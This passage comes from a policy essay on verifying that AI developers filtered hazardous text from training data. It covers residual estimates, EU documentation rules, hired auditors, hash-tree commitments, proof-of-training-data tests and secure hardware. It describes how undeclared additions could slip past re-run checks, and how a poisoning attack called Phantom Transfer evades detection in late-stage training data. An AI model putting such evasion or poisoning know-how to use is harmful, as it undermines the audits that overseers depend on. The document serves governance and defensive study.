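Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) come closer to the question of ordinary knowledge in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained small models (64 million parameters) on children's stories in English and Spanish, tried to keep them from learning Spanish, and varied the share of Spanish stories that the filter missed. With plain filtering, even a few missed stories made the models much better at predicting Spanish. But Spanish is probably easier to pick up this way than weapons knowledge, because every story repeats the same common words and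 grammar. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* raises the possibility that much larger models could acquire a dangerous ability from a few missed examples, but it doesn't include experiments on models large enough to test this.

### The smallest useful set of numbers

A developer could report enough for an auditor to estimate the residual in two different ways. The table continues the invented example.

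| What to report | Example | What an auditor can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering, and how many the filter removed | 1 billion; 80 million | Removal rate of 8 percent |
| Removed documents read, and how many were hazardous | 200,000; 24 | Precision of 0.012 percent, and about 9,600 hazardous documents caught |
| Documents planted, and how many the filter caught | 1,000; 950 | Recall of 95 percent, and a residual of about 505 |
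| Kept documents in each score band, how many people read, and how many were hazardous | 920 million; 300,000; 5 | A second estimate of the residual, 500, and an upper bound for each band |
| Known hazardous documents given to the labellers, and how many they recognized | 200; 180 | Labellers miss about 10 percent, so the counts from reading are slightly low |

The two estimates of the residual depend on different assumptions, so an auditor can check one against the other. If the estimate from the planted documents is 505 and the estimate from the reading is 5,000, the planted documents were probably too easy to catch. If the estimate from the reading is much lower than the one from the planted documents, the labellers may have missed some hazardous documents, or those documents may be in the lowest score band, where the auditor read only one in 9,000.

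The developer should give these figures for each stage of training and each major language, along with the definition the labellers used. None of them would reveal a source, a keyword or the text of a document. Sampling and labelling half a million documents would take substantial work, even if a language model did the first reading. A developer that wanted to start with less work could publish the removal count and the results for planted documents in each language. The auditor would then know how often the filter missed the kinds of documents the developer planted, but not how many hazardous documents were in the corpus.

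## Checking private data through confidential access and cryptographic proof

A developer that publishes a removal rate, a recall figure and an estimated residual could have invented all three, so someone outside the company has to check them against the corpus the model actually trained on. A regulator or hired auditor can inspect that data in confidence. Cryptography can make the inspection harder to cheat and, in some cases, reduce how much of the data the inspector has to see.

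### What EU regulators can ask to see

Besides the public summary, the AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code developers can sign to help show compliance, includes a form for this documentation. Developers that sign must complete the whole form, update it when the model changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the EU market.

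| Field | What the developer describes | Suggested length | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Cleaning and other processing, in general terms | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
| Unsuitable sources | Any methods for detecting illegal content, abuse images, unlawfully used personal data and other unsuitable material | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
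| Obtaining and selecting data | Methods of collecting, selecting and labeling data, and the models behind any synthetic data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Size | Number of tokens or documents, to two significant figures | None | AI Office (national authorities get one figure) |

The AI Office can therefore learn that a corpus has 15 trillion tokens, while the public learns only that it has more than 10 trillion. The field on unsuitable sources isn't limited to illegal content, so a developer could describe a weapons filter there. But the form has no field for the number of documents removed, the filter's recall, or how much of the targeted material remains. A developer could fill the curation field with a longer version of the vague sentences in its system cards. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute asks for more specific criteria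 on data curation.

The AI Office sees the answers only if it requests them. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The code limits each request to items the office strictly needs. Officials must keep the answers confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing them but doesn't require it.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to what the European Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The chapter lists "filtering and cleaning training data" first among its example safety measures. Its example of what to filter is text that might teach a model bad habits, such as written reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached an answer. A filter for weapons knowledge would also fall under this measure.

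Before releasing a model, these developers must send the AI Office a report that describes every safety measure they took and its limitations. A developer that counts a biology filter among its safety measures must therefore tell the regulator something about what the filter fails to do. This rule comes closer than any other EU documentation rule to requiring developers to report a residual, although a developer might try to satisfy it by writing that some documents could get through. A developer that treats its filter as ordinary data cleaning might not mention it at all. Anthropic's June system card, for example, left data filtering out of its list of protections against biological misuse.

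The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test of the model, and more if the AI Office asks. The chapter doesn't require random samples of training documents. An official could quickly tell from five randomly chosen removed documents whether a filter was mostly deleting irrelevant text, such as basketball news, though five are too few to measure the filter's precision well.

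The code requires developers to give some outside evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. This helps evaluators less when the safeguard is a data filter. A company can usually supply a version without refusal training, but it has one without the pretraining filter only if it trained a second model.

If the documents aren't enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Office can demand, including source code, weights and the computers that host the model. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The list doesn't mention training data. Employee-level access would seem to cover the corpus, but the regulation is about access to a model, and a developer could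 argue that the corpus isn't part of one.

Two other rules in the regulation would suit a data audit well. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. It can also require the developer to turn off logging of what inspectors look at, so the developer couldn't learn which documents they had sampled.

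### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia on August 24, 2026, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered informal questions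 about copyright.

The requests covered training data, but apparently as a copyright matter. Virkkunen didn't mention safety filtering in her account. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, adds that companies with the most advanced models got extra questions about Article 55, the part of the act on assessing and reducing serious risks. A company could have described a filter in its answer, but there is no public sign that the office asked how many documents any company had removed. The office had more urgent concerns, since the requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

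Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing to answer. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An engineer could use it to report that a team had loosened a filter shortly before training, which officials would be unlikely to learn from a 300-word description.

### Auditors that the companies hire

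In the United States, outside access depends on a voluntary agreement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signing it on September 29, 2026. The agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that officials have since met the companies, with SpaceX in xAI's place. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 to "monitor model safety", a phrase quoted in the headline *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

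That phrase leaves open whether the auditors will see training data. An auditor could monitor a model's safety only by testing it, and none of these accounts mentions training data. The standards for the companies' internal controls are due in January, so some auditors may start work before anyone has decided which controls they should check.

Each company could settle the question in its contract with the auditor. The contract would have to give the auditor access, at every stage of training, to the filter's logs, the documents the filter removed and a random sample of the documents it kept. It should also let the auditor publish the counts. Because the companies choose and pay the auditors, readers will have reason to discount a favorable report that omits them.

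### A public verdict on private evidence

In two recent reviews of Anthropic, METR, an independent evaluation group, could publish its conclusions but not all of its evidence. METR published one of them, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

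METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version can't check whether METR interpreted those examples correctly.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers have little basis for disputing the estimate.

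Outside readers have to trust that METR judged the evidence well, that Anthropic showed it everything relevant, and that the redactions were necessary. METR's criticism of Anthropic is a good sign that the company didn't control the conclusions, but it is much weaker evidence that METR saw everything.

These conclusions aren't about training data. A data auditor could ask readers to take less on trust, because its main results would be counts. Suppose an auditor reports that it drew 300,000 documents using its own random numbers and that experts found five hazardous ones. This reveals no trade secrets, and anyone can redo the arithmetic. Readers would still have to trust the experts' labels and trust that the company had shown the auditor the same corpus it used for training. Cryptography can help check that the corpus is the same.

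### Committing to a corpus with a hash tree

A commitment is a fingerprint of a dataset that the developer publishes in advance, so that nobody can change the data later without detection. The usual way to make one for a large corpus is a hash tree:

1. The developer computes a hash of each document.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It pairs and hashes the results in the same way until only one hash, called the root, is left.
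4. It publishes the root before training begins.

For a corpus of four documents, where H is the hash function and + joins two hashes together,

root = H( H( H(d₁) + H(d₂) ) + H( H(d₃) + H(d₄) ) )

With a common hash function, the Merkle root is 32 bytes long regardless of the corpus's size. Changing a comma in one document changes the root, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different corpus with the same root.

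Suppose an auditor later asks for document 3. The developer hands over the document, the hash of document 4, and the combined hash of documents 1 and 2. The auditor hashes document 3, joins the result to the hash of document 4, hashes again, joins that to the combined hash, and hashes once more. If the answer matches the published root, document 3 was in the corpus at that position. The auditor hasn't seen any of the other documents. In general, the developer has to supply

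number of extra hashes = log₂(number of documents)

For a billion documents this is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

A commitment would make sample audits much harder to rig. If the auditor's random number picks document 412,806,133, only one document will match the commitment, so the developer can't substitute a cleaner one. To stop outsiders from testing guesses against the hashes they receive, the developer can add a secret random value to each document before hashing it, and reveal that value only with the document.

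The European form has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash of its files, but no field for a hash of the training data. Adding one would take a single line, and the hash wouldn't disclose any source, keyword or removal rate.

A Merkle root alone doesn't show that a model was trained on the corpus. A developer could commit to a carefully filtered corpus, show it to the auditor, and train on a different one.

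### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to make that connection. The simplest check would be to repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Small irregularities in the hardware also prevent two runs from ever producing exactly the same weights.

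Under their proposal, the developer instead gives a verifier a transcript of the run. The transcript includes the data, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save during training. The verifier then tests whether the transcript is genuine.

The protocol first takes away the developer's control over the order of the documents. The developer calculates a number called a seed from the hashes of all n documents:

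seed = H( H(d₁) + H(d₂) + … + H(dₙ) + r )

Here r is a short random number that lets the developer try several runs on the same data. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order in which it is trained on the documents.

This prevents a developer from training on forbidden text and then finding harmless documents that would produce the same weights if used in a carefully chosen order. Altering one letter of one document produces a new seed, and therefore a new training order and new starting weights, so the developer would have to start the search again after every change.

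The next test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

A higher number means the model has memorized more of the document. The number usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model reads the document, then falls. The verifier can test 1 percent of the documents from each segment of training and check that the peaks match the training order recorded in the transcript.

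Finally, the verifier re-runs a few segments. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the documents listed for that segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint:

error = distance between the re-run and reported checkpoints / average distance the weights moved in the two versions of the segment

An honest transcript gives a small error but not zero, because of the hardware's irregularities.

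The researchers tried to beat these tests using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens of OpenWebText. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments. When they joined the start of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped suddenly at the join, and the model after the join showed no memorization of the documents supposedly used before it. Artificial checkpoints added to smooth the jump failed the memorization test. The tests also detected when the researchers had skipped some of the listed documents.

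Undeclared documents were harder to catch, because a verifier can't run the memorization test on documents it doesn't know about. But when the researchers added 5 percent extra text from GitHub to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and a re-run of that segment failed to match.

### What the verifier pays for and what it misses

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3 percent as much computing power as training, not counting re-runs. If the verifier repeats 10 of a run's 1,000 equal segments, that adds about another 1 percent.

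Suppose the developer trained on undeclared text in 300 of those 1,000 segments, and re-running an altered segment always reveals the text. Ten random re-runs would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one altered segment. If the developer had altered only five segments, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. Large additions to those five would stand out in the record of how far the weights moved, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of text in a few segments would escape both checks.

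This is a serious gap for safety filters. A developer that skipped O'Brien's strong filter, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, would have to hide a large amount of text throughout the run, and random re-runs would probably expose it. But re-runs could miss a few hundred dangerous papers among a billion documents. The researchers say that, for the same reason, their method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

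The method can also miss small direct changes to the weights, and a developer might be able to disguise a change by misreporting the training settings. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts at tasks become training data, because nobody can commit to data that don't exist yet. It can handle training in stages, since the developer can compute a new seed for each new dataset. But memorization was weaker near the end of training, and developers such as the Olmo team save selected data for the final stages.

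The largest model in the experiments had 1 billion parameters. The memorization effect grew stronger with size, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the method would work on a frontier model. The researchers call their tests an "opening proposal" and don't claim to have proved them secure.

The verifier also has to handle the developer's most valuable secrets and to own hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the work on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would give the verifier only hashes in advance, and the data and weights would never leave the cluster. If even one segment were too large for the verifier to rerun, the developer could rerun it and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then choose one of the shorter segments, and the two sides could repeat the process until a segment was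 small enough to check.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of verifying that a developer did *not* use a particular dataset. Checking a claim to have removed dangerous text requires this kind of verification. With a complete record of the training data, a verifier could simply search the record, but would first have to rule out small undeclared additions.

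### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that someone carried out a calculation correctly without seeing the private inputs. A developer could in principle prove that running certain training code on a corpus with a certain root produced a model with a certain hash. The verifier would see the code, the root, the model's hash and the proof. If the proof covered every step of training, there would be no unchecked segment where the developer could add a few extra papers.

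Cryptographic proof of a training run is expensive because the proof software has to turn each multiplication into equations, and it generally works with exact whole numbers instead of the rounded decimals that AI chips use. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered proving a whole training run this way impractically slow. If a proof took 100 times as much computing as the calculation it covered, a proof of IBM's final pretraining run for Granite 3 8B, which cost about $2 million, would cost about $200 million.

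Proving that a filter ran would take much less computation. O'Brien's two-step filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, so at the same overhead, the proof would take no more computing power than the training run. It would show that the filter had checked every document under the root, but not that the model had trained on those documents.

Secure hardware avoids most of the extra computing. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor. The processor runs a program in protected memory and signs an attestation, a statement that includes a hash of the program. If the program also hashes the documents it reads, the attestation can also include the root hash of the corpus. The verifier checks the signature with a public key from the manufacturer.

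The verifier then has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted a key, which is a lot to assume when the developer keeps the machines in its own building. A large run also needs attestations from thousands of processors, along with protected connections between them. Nvidia makes both AI chips and AI models, so an auditor who checked one of its models this way might have to rely on Nvidia's own signature.

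| Method | What the verifier sees | What the verifier depends on | Extra computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data | Data, code and weights | Its own tests and re-runs | 1.3 percent of training, plus re-runs | Small undeclared additions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Code, hashes and a proof | The mathematics of the proof | Many times the training run | Cost |
| Secure hardware | Hashes and signed statements | The chip's maker and its physical security | Relatively little | Extracted keys or flaws in the chip |

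### From a proven corpus to a checked filter

All of these methods can show that a model came from a particular corpus, but none of them shows that the corpus is clean. A developer could use any of them to prove, quite truthfully, that it had trained on thousands of weapons manuals. To check a data-level safety claim, an auditor would have to combine a commitment with tests of the filter and a reading of the documents:

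1. The developer publishes a root for the raw documents and a hash of the filter, including its threshold. After filtering, it publishes a root for the documents it kept. It does this for each stage of training and for synthetic data.
2. The auditor runs the committed filter on all the kept documents. The filter should reject none of them.
3. The auditor runs the filter on a random sample of the raw documents to check the removal rate. With 100,000 documents and a true rate of 0.3 percent, the estimate would usually be within about 0.03 points.
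4. Experts read a random sample of the kept documents, and the auditor counts how many planted test documents the filter caught. These results give an estimate of the residual.
5. A verifier checks that the model trained on the kept documents, and that the final weights have the same hash as the released model.

Rerunning the filter on the kept documents would show whether the developer really ran the published version on the whole corpus, which publishing the filter alone can't show. If the developer hid individual tokens from training instead of removing documents, the root would also have to cover the record of hidden tokens.

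| What went wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The developer published a strict filter but used a looser one | Running the committed filter on the kept documents |
| The developer left synthetic data unfiltered | The same check, if the root covers synthetic data |
| The filter misses dangerous text in Spanish | Planted documents in Spanish, and possibly the experts' reading |
| The developer trained on a different corpus | The memorization tests and re-runs |
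| The developer added a few hundred dangerous papers during training | Possibly nothing, without a full proof or secure hardware |
| Someone replaced the model after the audit | Comparing the hash of the weights |

Banerjee and Aarne worry about the last of these. They recommend that developers sign each checkpoint and verify where it came from at every stage, so that nobody can substitute a poisoned model. Anyone can check the hash of a model they have downloaded. For a closed model, someone with inside access would have to confirm that the company's servers are running the audited weights.

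Some dangerous data would pass every check on the list. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, which poisons data used in the later stages of training. Even a language model given an exact description of the attack couldn't pick out the poisoned examples. An auditor could prove that such examples were in the corpus and that the model had trained on them without knowing that they were harmful.

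Several outsiders could divide this work. Biologists could read the sample without seeing the weights, and a computing laboratory could re-run segments without knowing what makes a virology paper dangerous. Each would see less of the company's private material than one auditor who did everything.

However, the developer has to publish the roots before training starts. A root published after the model's release would show only that the stored data hadn't changed since the root was published, and the developer could have cleaned up the data before then.
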